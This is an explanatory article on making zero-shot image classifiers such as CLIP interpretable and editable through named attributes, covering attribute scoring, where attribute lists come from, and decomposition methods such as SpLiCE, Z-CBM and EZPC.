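# Inspecting and editing zero-shot image classifiers through named attributes

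## Zero-shot image classifiers and attribute lists

A zero-shot image classifier sorts images into classes given only as text. For example, a user supplies a photograph and the words "lemon" and "eggplant", and the model picks one of the two words without labelled example pictures for the task. The best-known such model is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI published in 2021. These classifiers are easy to extend to new classes, but they return a class without an explanation. One remedy is to identify attributes in the image first and then use them to choose the class. An attribute is a short phrase that names a visible property, such as "red crest" or "dimpled skin"; many papers call it a "concept" or "descriptor". If the class follows from a list of attributes, a person can see which ones determined the decision and edit the list to change it.

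### CLIP and its decision rule

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a vector of several hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into an embedding of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Each training step compared every image in a batch of 32,768 pairs with every text, then adjusted the encoders to raise the similarity of each image to its own text and lower its similarity to the other 32,767. The team abandoned an earlier version that predicted the exact words of each caption because it learned far more slowly. CLIP therefore learns which text as a whole goes with which image, and the training objective has no term for single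 properties such as colour or shape.

The similarity in question is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If both vectors have length 1, it equals their dot product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. To classify an image, CLIP embeds the image as a vector v and the name of each class k as a vector tₖ, and chooses the class with the highest similarity:

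predicted class = argmaxₖ (v · tₖ)

CLIP also rescales the similarities and converts them into probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged.

Because captions on the internet are rarely single words, Radford and colleagues put each class name in the sentence "A photo of a {label}." This raised accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 classes, by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the text embeddings of 80 such sentences for each class added another 3.5 points. The best CLIP model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

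"Zero-shot" has a looser meaning here than in earlier work. In computer vision, the term usually referred to object categories absent from a model's training data, whereas Radford and colleagues use it for datasets that the model was not trained on. CLIP's training data almost certainly included many captioned images of lemons, but it did not include a set of images labelled for the task at hand.

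The rule leaves a user with one number per class. That number is a dot product, a sum over the coordinates of two vectors, but the coordinates have no names. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, describe CLIP's embeddings as high-dimensional and entangled, with little to show which visual properties drive a decision. Suppose CLIP labels a photo of a yellow eggplant "lemon". The similarity scores for "lemon" and "eggplant" do not show whether colour caused the error, and the user has no setting for giving colour less weight. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, criticise the standard rule for giving no explanation of why it chose a category and no way to adjust the criteria.

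A user can still reword the prompt to clarify which class is meant. For example, "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete, so for a dataset of pets Radford and colleagues added "a type of pet" to every class name, which helped. But rewording changes the whole text embedding at once, so it is a poor way to control which properties the model uses.

General multimodal language models, which take images and text and answer in words, can now also classify images zero-shot. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, 2026) gave several of them the full list of ImageNet class names and asked for one name per image. When an answer wasn't on the list, they embedded it as text and took the nearest class name. On 625 of the classes, GPT-4o scored 76.4% and SigLIP 2, a newer model of the CLIP type, scored 84.1%. After annotators corrected the labels, the scores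 rose to 82.4% and 87.1%, so faulty labels accounted for part of the gap. The comparison used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and left out GPT-5 because of problems with its API, so it does not show how well the strongest general models perform.

A general model can give reasons for its classification, but those reasons are more generated text, and the classification may not depend on them. Menon and Vondrick raise the same objection to earlier systems that generated a written explanation alongside a classification. Most experiments on editing attributes use CLIP-type models, in which every similarity is a number the experimenter can read, split up and change.

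### Attribute-based recognition before CLIP

Classifying images through attributes is older than CLIP. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise classes that had no training images. They described each class by properties it shares with others, such as shape and colour. A system can learn to detect these properties from pictures of other classes, and then recognise a new class from its description alone, with no further training. To test this, they assembled Animals with Attributes, a dataset of over 30,000 images of 50 animal classes, and took the descriptions from an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with each animal. People could read the attributes, but their main purpose was to make it possible to recognise unseen classes.

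*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes classifiers designed to let users read and correct the attributes behind a prediction. Each model has the form f(g(x)), where g predicts a set of named attributes from the image x, and f computes the class from those predictions alone. On photos of 200 bird species, the best version used 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and misclassified 19.9% of the photos, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. But a user who sees a wrong attribute can overwrite it and let f recompute the class. On knee x-rays, where the model graded arthritis from ten clinical signs, supplying the true values of only two signs reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. This control depends on f receiving only the attribute predictions. If a side channel also runs directly from the image to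 the class, information about an attribute may pass through it, and overwriting that attribute no longer isolates its effect. Unlike CLIP, a concept bottleneck model needs training images annotated with attributes and can predict only the classes on which it was trained.

### The additive attribute score

Menon and Vondrick combined the two lines of work. Their method keeps CLIP as it is and replaces the single class name with a list of attributes for each class, which they obtained by asking the language model GPT-3. CLIP compares the image with each attribute on the list, and the resulting similarity is the attribute score. The score of the class is the mean:

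s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) × Σ φ(d, x), summed over all d in D(c)

Here x is the image, c the class, D(c) the list of attributes for that class, |D(c)| the number of attributes, and φ(d, x) the score of attribute d. The classifier picks the class with the highest mean. Because the scores are added, a missing attribute lowers the total without ruling the class out, as it should when a photo shows a bird from behind and hides its beak. Dividing by the number of attributes lets classes have lists of different lengths. Each attribute contributes its own score divided by that number, and the contributions sum exactly to the class score.

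Averaging the similarities gives the same result as taking the dot product of the image embedding with the average of the attribute embeddings. This is close to how the original CLIP work averaged the embeddings of 80 prompts, apart from any rescaling of the averaged vector. According to Menon and Vondrick, the difference is that their method computes the similarities separately before averaging them, so a person can inspect each one.

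The project page for *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models* (2023) gives some actual scores, which appear to be cosine similarities multiplied by 100. "Breakfast burrito" scores 31.4, the mean of its seven attribute scores, which range from 32.2 for "eggs" to 30.7 for "cheese". A difference of a fraction of a point can decide which class the classifier picks.

The method is not a strict bottleneck, because CLIP receives the class name along with each attribute, as in "lemon, which has dimpled skin". Menon and Vondrick keep the name because descriptions are relative. A "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant. As a result, every attribute score for a lemon is partly a score for the word "lemon", and the name acts much like the side channel in a leaky bottleneck. With the largest CLIP model, the method reached 76.2% on ImageNet, against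 73.0% for the class name alone. But the original CLIP team also reached 76.2%, using 80 hand-written prompts with no class-specific attributes, so the gain is weak evidence that the attributes themselves improve accuracy.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. CLIP classifies a photo of a yellow eggplant as either "lemon" or "eggplant", and each label has three attributes. For simplicity, the example treats each score as if it measured the attribute alone.

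| Class | Attribute | Attribute score | Contribution to class score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | yellow | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Lemon | oval | 0.26 | 0.087 |
| Lemon | dimpled skin | 0.20 | 0.067 |
| Eggplant | purple | 0.18 | 0.060 |
| Eggplant | glossy | 0.27 | 0.090 |
| Eggplant | green cap | 0.27 | 0.090 |

The mean is 0.253 for lemon and 0.24 for eggplant, so the classifier predicts "lemon". The table also shows the reasons for this prediction, which the two means alone would not reveal. "Yellow" contributes most to the lemon mean, while "purple" lowers the eggplant mean.

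A user who doesn't want colour to determine the label can edit the classifier by deleting "yellow" from the lemon list. The mean of the two remaining scores is 0.23, which is below eggplant's 0.24, so the classifier now outputs "eggplant".

Deleting an attribute lowers a class's score only if that attribute scored above the class mean. A user might reasonably have deleted "dimpled skin" instead, because the photo shows a smooth surface, but that would have raised lemon to 0.28 and widened its lead. Deleting "purple" from the eggplant list would also have corrected the answer, by raising eggplant to 0.27. Deleting "yellow" leaves the lemon class without a colour attribute for every later photo, so a real lemon may become harder to tell from a lime. The "purple" edit would instead make ordinary purple eggplants harder to recognise.

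### Reading, truth and control

This example raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a person can interpret the decision, whether that interpretation accurately describes the model, and whether changing the attributes changes the decision as intended.

A list of three plain words is easy to read, but longer lists are harder, and Ozdemir and colleagues use 4,751 attributes for ImageNet. The words must also describe something visible. For "jackfruit", GPT-3 gave Menon and Vondrick attributes of taste and smell, which are easy to understand but useless for explaining how a model classified a photograph.

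The additive rule guarantees that the contributions sum to the score, but not that the number beside "yellow" measures yellowness. Menon and Vondrick found that the phrase "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat" scored highly on stock photos of jaguars, especially those with the word "stock" printed on them. A person reading that score would think it measured the animal's build. Concept bottleneck models, which learn from annotated attributes, have a similar problem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced the predicted attributes back to the input images and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there. Recent general models also recognise some attributes much better than others. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked the open model InternVL3 about the parts of birds. It was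 right about eye colour 85% of the time, wing colour 30% and tail shape 10%.

A model can have the right structure and still respond badly to correction, so control should be tested separately. Koh and colleagues trained one version of their x-ray model with heavy emphasis on the final grade and little on the clinical signs. When they replaced its predicted signs with the true ones, its error rose slightly, because the values in the bottleneck no longer closely matched the signs they were named after. By contrast, an edit helped Menon and Vondrick's classifier, which often missed weddings from other cultures and whose list for "wedding" included a groom in a tuxedo. They added alternatives with other dress, such as a dashiki or a kimono, and accuracy on those photos rose considerably.

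## Where the attribute words come from

GPT-3 wrote the wedding list, including the tuxedo, from the word "wedding" without any photograph. Earlier systems took their attributes from people, and some newer ones extract them from image captions. These sources differ in cost, in the mistakes they tend to introduce, and in the size of the attribute pool they produce. An attribute pool is the full set of candidate attributes a method draws from, and it may hold a few dozen phrases or several million.

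### Lists made by people

The bird attributes in Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model come from CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Wah, Branson and colleagues took its 312 attributes from an online tool for identifying birds, as they describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. All are visual, and most describe the colour, pattern or shape of one part of the bird.

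The attribute words already existed, but labelling photographs with them took a lot of work. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 28 questions about each photograph, which makes about 330,000 answers even with one worker per photograph. Wah and colleagues warn that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjective judgement than species labels. The survey *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (2016) reports that annotators also disagreed about which of two images showed more of an attribute, and that one research team responded by modelling each annotator's use of the word separately. CLIP makes such labels unnecessary because it can score any phrase against any image, but it still needs a list of phrases.

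Most sets of classes have no field guide to copy from, and a list that describes the classes well may still fail to separate them. Parikh and Grauman (2011), in *Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes*, saw a conflict here. Experts list properties that have names, but a computer may be unable to detect them or use them to tell the classes apart. An algorithm can find distinctions that do separate the classes, but many of these have no name. Their procedure divides the work between the two:

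1. The software classifies a set of labelled images using the attributes collected so far, and finds a group of classes that it often confuses.
2. It computes a boundary that splits the images of those classes into two sets.
3. It compares this boundary with those that people have already named, and discards it if it looks unlikely to have a name.
4. It shows a person 45 images, ordered from one side of the boundary to the other.
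5. The person names the property that changes across the images, or rejects the split. A named property joins the list, and the cycle starts again.

Parikh and Grauman tried this on eight kinds of outdoor scene and eight animals, and showed each possible split to 20 workers. The workers named one split "spotted" and another "congested", but found no clear name for a split with elephants, lions, polar bears and sheep on one side and gorillas, giraffes and giant pandas on the other, although it was useful for telling the animals apart. About 12 of the 20 workers gave the same word for the 50 most obvious splits, but only about six did for the 50 subtlest. Some of the words, such as "endangered" and "unfriendly", don't describe anything visible in a photograph, so people make this error as well as language models.

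On the animals, the attributes found this way gave higher accuracy than an equal number from the cognitive scientists' table that Lampert and colleagues had used. On the scenes, they gave higher accuracy than the hand-made list when the software worked from colour, but lower accuracy when it worked from layout features designed to capture the properties on that list. Using every split, not only the named ones, would have been more accurate still. Because the procedure needs labelled images of every class, it cannot supply attributes for a purely zero-shot task.

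People also use visual properties for which they have no word. *A Crowdsourcing Procedure for the Discovery of Non-Obvious Attributes of Social Image* (2014) raises this objection to Parikh and Grauman's approach, noting that someone who has never heard of "minimalism" can still rank photographs of living rooms by it. For *PACO* (2023), a dataset of the parts and attributes of common objects, annotators compared pairs of objects. They reported that more than half of the differences in shape involved attributes they couldn't name, so the team dropped shape from its list. Colour distinguished at least 75% of the pairs. The remaining attributes were enough to tell the objects apart, but a list built this way will describe colour much better than shape.

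### Attributes people choose and attributes a model uses

People can also select attributes from an existing list. In *Selective Concept Models*, Barker, Collins and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model works with attributes chosen this way. They trained a bird classifier to work from any subset of CUB's 28 attribute groups by hiding a random selection of groups at each training step. For each photograph, an algorithm then chose the most useful groups by starting with all 28 and repeatedly removing the one whose absence left the model's confidence in its answer highest.

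The team recruited 30 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person saw 30 photographs and ticked as many of the 28 groups as seemed relevant to predicting the species, which produced 900 selections. When several people judged the same photograph, their selections differed by 9.6 groups on average. Barker and colleagues then gave the model only the groups that people had ticked. The model still did all the classifying, with these results:

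| Number of groups | Accuracy with people's choice | Accuracy with random choice | Accuracy with the algorithm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 4.4% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 18.9% | 26.9% | 71.1% |
| 6 | 42.7% | 55.5% | 75.5% |
| 12 | 53.0% | 71.3% | 75.8% |

With all 28 groups the model reached 75.3%, so six well-chosen groups were enough. Groups chosen by people did worse than randomly chosen ones at every size. Participants often ticked "shape" and "bill length", which the algorithm seldom chose. They rarely ticked "nape colour" or "under tail colour", and some said they found such terms hard to understand.

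Barker and colleagues point out that the participants were not necessarily bird experts, and that the test measures how useful an attribute is to this model, which may differ from how useful it is to a person. The scores also call for caution because the training labels were identical for every bird of a species. The model may therefore have learned to predict the colour under the tail even when the photograph hides it, whereas a participant would sensibly leave it out. The low scores are thus weak evidence that people describe birds badly, but they suggest that people are poor at guessing which attributes a particular model relies on. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mismatch, in which people's corrections often made a model's attribute values more accurate without improving its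 final answers.

### Asking a language model

A language model can write a list of attributes for every class in a dataset at little cost. For each class, Menon and Vondrick asked GPT-3 what features are useful for distinguishing it in a photo. They also wrote the start of the answer, which said that there are several useful visual features and ended with a hyphen. GPT-3 continues the text it receives, so it usually produced a bulleted list, which a program can split into separate attributes. Placing one or two sample lists before the question, such as one for a lemur, made the format more reliable.

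Because GPT-3 was trained on a large body of text, it could also describe things that CLIP had never seen. Menon and Vondrick added five images of Wordle, a word game that became popular after CLIP's training, to the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. All five appeared in the top ten results when they searched with GPT-3's attributes, while a search with the name alone found none of them.

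They also report three kinds of error in the lists:

- **Properties a camera cannot record.** The taste and smell listed for jackfruit are an example, although the prompt asked for visual features.
- **The wrong meaning of a word.** In ImageNet, "Vespa" is a make of scooter. GPT-3 described a wasp, which is what the word means in Italian. The name "Vespa scooter" avoided the error.
- **Repeated items.** The list for "hair spray" gave the same attribute more than once. If nobody removes the copy, the attribute counts twice in the class average.

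Menon and Vondrick described repetition as rare and expected it to fade as language models improved. Better models are less certain to fix the wasp error, because the prompt contained only a name, and a name can have several meanings. GPT-3 tended to describe the most common one, which worked for "St. Bernard" (the dog, not the saint), but a dataset may use a name in a less common sense.

Pratt, Covert and colleagues, in *What does a platypus look like?*, used GPT-3 to write whole sentences instead of lists. In their method, CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models), a person writes a few questions like the one in the title, and GPT-3 answers each one ten times. Five questions gave 50 sentences for each ImageNet class. CLIP embeds the sentences and averages them into one vector per class. When a class name was ambiguous, the team added its category, much as Radford and colleagues had.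 For example, they asked for a description of a "pet boxer", and they also added the category to "Tornado" in a dataset of aircraft.

With the same CLIP model, CuPL reached 76.69% on ImageNet, compared with 75.54% for the 80 hand-written templates and 75.00% for Menon and Vondrick's lists. A simpler version used the same three questions for all 15 datasets in the study and beat the hand-written templates on 13 of them. Those templates had required 175 different sentences. Pratt and colleagues suggest that the strict list format lowers Menon and Vondrick's accuracy somewhat, but they acknowledge that the format keeps a score for each attribute. In a typical CuPL sentence, a platypus "looks like a beaver with a ducks bill". The sentence mixes several properties with the class name, and the method averages it with 49 others. A user can delete the sentence but can't see a separate score for the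 bill.

### Attributes that separate similar classes

Esfandiarpoor and Bach (2024) argue in *Follow-up Differential Descriptions* that a class's attributes should depend on the other classes in the task, because an attribute can be true and visible without helping to tell those classes apart. In their example, the color brown distinguishes sparrows from goldfinches but not from wrens, which are also brown, so the sparrow's conical bill is more useful there.

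Their method, FuDD, starts from the classes the classifier confuses, as Parikh and Grauman's did, but needs no labelled images. CLIP first classifies the image with ordinary prompts, and FuDD keeps the classes most similar to the image, for example the top ten. For each pair of these classes, a language model lists the visual differences and writes a matching pair of captions. One pair describes the black-footed albatross as having a yellow bill and the Laysan albatross as having a pink one. CLIP then chooses among the ten classes again, using the new captions. Keeping ten classes limits the comparisons to 45 pairs, instead of the 499,500 pairs formed by ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

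Esfandiarpoor and Bach compared FuDD with lists like Menon and Vondrick's, using GPT-3.5 to write both. When FuDD considered every class, it was more accurate by an average of 1.44 percentage points across 12 datasets with a small CLIP model, and by 2.41 points with a large one. Considering only the top ten classes preserved most of the gain. With the large model, accuracy on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, improved by 13.95 points, and without that dataset the average gain falls to about 1.4 points. On ImageNet the gain was 0.63 points.

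The top-ten version also makes the classifier harder to inspect. The captions for "sparrow" depend on which other classes CLIP scores highly for each image, so the class has no single list that a person could read and correct.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Image Recognition in Vision-Language Models through Human-like Concept Guidance*, test each attribute before using it. Their system draws several rival classes at random and prompts a language model for an attribute that sets the target class apart from them. It then gives the language model only the attribute and the candidate classes, and checks whether the model picks the right one. The more often the model succeeds, the more weight the system gives the attribute. For a hammerhead, "a hammer-shaped head" should get more weight than "a dorsal fin", which also fits a great white shark.

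This test uses no images, so if the language model wrongly associates an attribute with a class, it may repeat the mistake when it checks its own work. Liu and colleagues recognise that language models invent attributes, and that another object may hide the shark's head in a particular photograph, so their system adjusts the weights again for each image.

### Revising the list with feedback from images

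Some methods use images to find what is wrong with an attribute list and then rewrite it. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (Jiang, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) starts with the problem of how long the list should be. For the 200 CUB species, one earlier method used a pool of 10,000 attributes and another used 32. The paper addresses this with an agent, a language model that works through a task in repeated steps and acts on the results.

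The agent proposes attributes, and the system uses them to train a concept bottleneck model on a few representative images of each class. The agent examines which classes each attribute supports, then deletes near-duplicates and attributes that support no class. If a class has no attribute that identifies it, the agent asks the language model for new ones and lists that class's deleted attributes in the prompt so that it doesn't suggest them again. The cycle ends when every class has attributes that identify it.

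The agent also fact-checks each pairing of an attribute with a class by asking a language model whether the attribute is a critical feature of the class, occasionally present, or unrelated. If the answer is "unrelated", the system stops that attribute from counting in favour of the class.

Jiang and colleagues report a 6% gain in accuracy across six datasets and a gain of about 30% in interpretability. Language models graded interpretability by judging whether the attributes behind a prediction were true and distinctive. Language models had also written the attributes and checked the facts, so the 30% figure doesn't show that people would find the lists better. The method also needs example images from every class, so it loses the main convenience of a zero-shot classifier.

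### Phrases from captions

Captions are another source of attribute words. Unlike a list written from a class name, they accompany actual pictures. Searching them for attributes predates CLIP, and *Reasoning about Fine-grained Attribute Phrases using Reference Games* (2017) cites earlier work that did so by looking for frequent phrases. Parikh and Grauman had already noted that people seldom state the obvious in web text, so a computer might process a great deal of text about televisions and microwave ovens without learning that both are rectangular.

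Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*, collected phrases on a much larger scale. They ran a parser over the captions from four image datasets and extracted every noun phrase, about 20 million in all. They then removed phrases that were too long or too similar to one another, and optionally those too close to a class name, which left about 5 million.

The Z-CBM method needs no training. For each image, it retrieves the 2,048 phrases whose embeddings are most similar to the image's, then selects and weights some of them to approximate the image embedding. CLIP compares this approximation with the class names. This takes about 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.3 for an earlier model with a fixed list and trained weights.

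Yamaguchi and colleagues also ran Z-CBM with a pool that GPT-3 wrote from the ImageNet class names. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for this pool and for the caption pools. Ordinary CLIP, using class names alone, scored 61.88%.

| Source of the pool | Number of phrases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from class names | 4,000 | 59.18% |
| Flickr30K captions | 45,000 | 61.52% |
| CC3M captions | 186,000 | 62.38% |
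| YFCC15M captions | 2.20 million | 62.45% |
| CC12M captions | 2.58 million | 62.42% |
| All four caption sets | 5.12 million | 62.70% |

The full caption pool beats the GPT-3 pool by 3.5 points, but it is also more than a thousand times larger. Even the smallest caption pool has 11 times as many phrases as GPT-3's. Pool size matters particularly for this method because it retrieves 2,048 phrases. That is about half of the GPT-3 pool, including many phrases that have little to do with the image, but only the closest 0.04% of the full caption pool. To isolate the effect of the source, one would have to compare pools of equal size, for example by cutting the caption pool to 4,000 phrases.

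Another result in the same comparison suggests that GPT-3's words were not the main problem. CDM, an earlier method, used a GPT-3 pool of the same size but learned its weights from labelled ImageNet images. It reached 62.52%, almost as much as Z-CBM with 5 million phrases. Beyond a certain size, larger caption pools helped little, and going from 186,000 phrases to 5.12 million added 0.32 points.

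Caption phrases also differ in kind from the attributes on a GPT-3 list. For a photograph of a West Highland white terrier, the phrases that Z-CBM selected included "white wheaten dog" and "modern sofa", which describes something in the photograph rather than the breed. Z-CBM also gave a negative weight to "Maltese dog terrier", which comes close to naming a rival class. Caption pools may therefore owe some of their accuracy to phrases that act as class names. Such phrases would help Z-CBM choose the right label, but a user would learn little from them about which visible properties mattered.

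An attribute pool's coverage depends on what people photograph and write about. On a dataset of bird species, Z-CBM scored 46.70% with the Flickr30K phrases and 51.75% with the full pool, compared with 51.80% for ordinary CLIP. A pool of everyday captions may therefore be adequate for ImageNet but lack the words a specialist would use.

### Checking a machine-made list

A pool like Z-CBM's, with 5 million phrases, is too large to read, so a person can check only the phrases that the method retrieves for a sample of images. A list for a single class is short enough to read in full. In either case, the person should check that each attribute is visible, is true, and fits the intended meaning of the class name, and that the list as a whole is not too narrow.

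An attribute should usually be visible in the photographs being classified. "Under tail colour" is a visual property, but it doesn't help when the bird is facing the camera. Comparing the attribute list with a handful of typical images will reveal such cases, as well as more obvious ones like the smell of jackfruit.

A wrong word sense is easiest to spot by reading the whole list at once. Wings and a stinger clearly don't belong to a scooter, but "muscular" could describe either a boxer dog or a human boxer. Adding the type of category to the prompt, as Pratt and colleagues did, prevents many of these errors.

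It is harder for a non-expert to judge whether an attribute is true of a class. Few people know which albatross has the pink bill, so a false claim about it would look as plausible as a true one. A second language model can flag unlikely pairings, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. For specialist classes, a field guide or a set of correctly labelled photographs is a better check.

A list of attributes can pass all of these checks and still be culturally narrow. "A groom wearing a tuxedo" is visible, uses the right sense of "wedding" and is true of many weddings, but the list may leave out clothing worn at others, such as a kimono. Finding such omissions requires comparing the list with photographs from other places or asking people who know other customs. Taking the words from captions does not remove the problem. Yamaguchi and colleagues warn that their pool may contain biased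 vocabulary and recommend cleaning it with a filter such as Detoxify, a program that detects abusive language. Such a filter can remove offensive phrases, but it can't supply missing attributes.

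## How a decision is divided among attributes

Once a class has a list of attributes, each attribute still needs a weight. Menon and Vondrick's mean gives every attribute on a class's list the same weight, whereas SpLiCE, Z-CBM and EZPC calculate the weights. SpLiCE and Z-CBM rebuild each image's embedding separately from attribute embeddings, while EZPC trains a single matrix for all images. Each method replaces CLIP's direct comparison of image and class name with a calculation that goes through attributes. The result is a surrogate, a readable model that approximates CLIP but whose predictions may differ.

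### SpLiCE

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, start from the idea that the CLIP embedding of a photo of a dog on a beach should be close to a weighted sum of the embeddings for "dog" and "beach". To check this, they placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and embedded the result. With ImageNet pictures, the combined image's embedding was close to a weighted sum of the two original embeddings, with average weights of 0.48 and 0.45. The cosine similarity between this sum and the actual embedding was 0.76, so CLIP's embeddings are only approximately additive.

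SpLiCE has a fixed vocabulary of 15,000 entries: the 10,000 most common words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large public collection of images with captions. Some entries name properties, such as "silver", but many name objects, such as "coffee". For each image, SpLiCE finds the weights that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0

Here z is the image embedding, C is a matrix with one attribute embedding per column, and w is the list of weights, so Cw is the weighted sum of the attribute embeddings. The first term is the squared distance between Cw and z. The second is a penalty on the total weight, and λ sets its strength. An attribute keeps a weight above zero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so most weights end up at exactly zero. In the main experiments, about 5 to 20 attributes remained per image. Bhalla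 and colleagues chose this range partly because earlier research found that people understand explanations best when they contain fewer than 32 concepts.

The weights cannot be negative because a negative amount of "tiger" is hard to interpret. Even antonyms do not have opposite embeddings. Across 71 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.72, whereas exactly opposite embeddings would score −1. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative weights, the fit improved slightly, but the selected words matched human captions less well.

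A sum of text embeddings also tends to approximate an image embedding poorly, because CLIP places images and texts in different regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. SpLiCE reduces this gap by subtracting the average image embedding from each image and the average attribute embedding from each attribute, then rescaling the results to length 1. After finding the weights, it adds the image average back to the weighted sum of attribute embeddings and compares the result with the class names as CLIP would.

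The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the class score splits into parts. Apart from a scaling factor that is the same for all classes, the contribution of attribute j to class k is

wⱼ × (cⱼ · tₖ)

where cⱼ is the attribute embedding and tₖ the embedding of the class name. The weight wⱼ depends only on the image, and the dot product only on the two texts. An attribute can therefore have a large weight and still not affect the choice, if it fits "lemon" and "eggplant" equally well. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) accordingly classes SpLiCE as a method of interpretation more than a classifier. One part of the score belongs to no attribute, because the image average that SpLiCE adds back has its own similarity to each class name. When Bhalla and colleagues decomposed this average, they got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics",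 so it seems to hold little about any particular subject.

The decompositions consist mostly of nouns. ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, for instance, are decomposed into "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues suspect that a noun often replaces several adjectives, as "lemon" can replace "yellow" and "fruit". Such nouns keep the description short, but they don't help a user find out whether colour led CLIP to mistake a yellow eggplant for a lemon.

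The rebuilt embeddings often classify well. With 20 to 35 attributes per image, SpLiCE scored 66% to CLIP's 67% on a dataset of scenes, but 83% to CLIP's 92% on VOC 2007. With 512 attributes, the same as the number of coordinates in the embedding, it matched CLIP's 55.2% on ImageNet. Yet the rebuilt embeddings are not very similar to the originals, and embeddings rebuilt from a vocabulary of random vectors were often about as close. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the meaning of an image and drops other information that CLIP stores.

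In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) treat the same gap as a loss of information that can harm classification. Their alternative finds the main directions in a set of image embeddings, then rotates them so that each image depends on only a few. This fits the embeddings more closely, but someone must then work out what each direction means from the images or texts that score highest on it. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) uses SpLiCE because the entries in its vocabulary already have names.

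### Z-CBM

Z-CBM also rebuilds the image embedding, but from the 2,048 phrases it has retrieved for that image. It finds the weights W that minimise

‖v − FW‖² + λ Σ |Wᵢ|

The vector v is the image embedding, and F holds the embeddings of the retrieved phrases. As in SpLiCE, the first term measures how badly the weighted sum FW fits the image, and the second penalizes the total size of the weights. Statisticians call this kind of regression the lasso. The penalty is useful here because many retrieved phrases are nearly the same, and the lasso tends to keep one and drop the rest. Z-CBM then picks the class name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to FW.

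The second term uses absolute values because Z-CBM allows negative weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues print "NOT" in front of attributes with negative weights, which is easy to misread as meaning that the model detected the attribute's absence. A negative weight only means that subtracting the phrase's embedding improves the fit. CLIP also represents negation poorly. Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.87 between a word and the same word with "not" before it.

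The explanations also contain many more phrases than the top five shown in the examples. Yamaguchi and colleagues set λ at 0.00001, which leaves more than 10% of the retrieved phrases, or over 200 per image, with a nonzero weight.

Over 12 datasets, Z-CBM's accuracy averaged 54.28% and CLIP's 53.73%. Z-CBM was 2.0 points more accurate than CLIP on a dataset of human actions and 1.5 points less accurate on car models. A perfect copy of the image embedding would have given exactly CLIP's accuracy, so the average gain must come from differences between the copy and the original. Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the gain to the modality gap. The copy is built from text embeddings, and it was about half as far from the class names as the original image embedding was. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the shorter distance causes the higher accuracy.

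### EZPC

EZPC, short for "Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts", does its fitting in advance. Ozdemir and colleagues train a matrix A with one column per attribute. Each column is a direction in CLIP's embedding space. Multiplying an embedding by A gives its dot product with every direction, and these numbers are the attribute activations. EZPC calculates them for both the image embedding v and the class embedding tₖ:

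image activations: a = vA
class activations: bₖ = tₖA
score of class k = Σ aⱼ × bₖⱼ, summed over all attributes j

Attribute j contributes aⱼ × bₖⱼ to the score of class k, and EZPC predicts the class with the highest total. Because any class name has a text embedding, EZPC can also score classes absent from its training.

At the start of training, each column of A is the text embedding of its attribute, for example "red crest". Training then adjusts A to reduce the sum of two losses:

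- **The matching loss** is the average squared difference between the entries of A and the original text embeddings. It penalises a direction for moving away from the phrase that named it.
- **The reconstruction loss** compares EZPC's scores with CLIP's. For each training image, it converts both sets of class scores into probabilities and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is zero when they are identical.

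Ozdemir and colleagues multiply the reconstruction loss by a factor λ, which they set to 1 for most datasets and to 5 for birds and scenes. CLIP does not change. The training images need no labels because the target is CLIP's own output.

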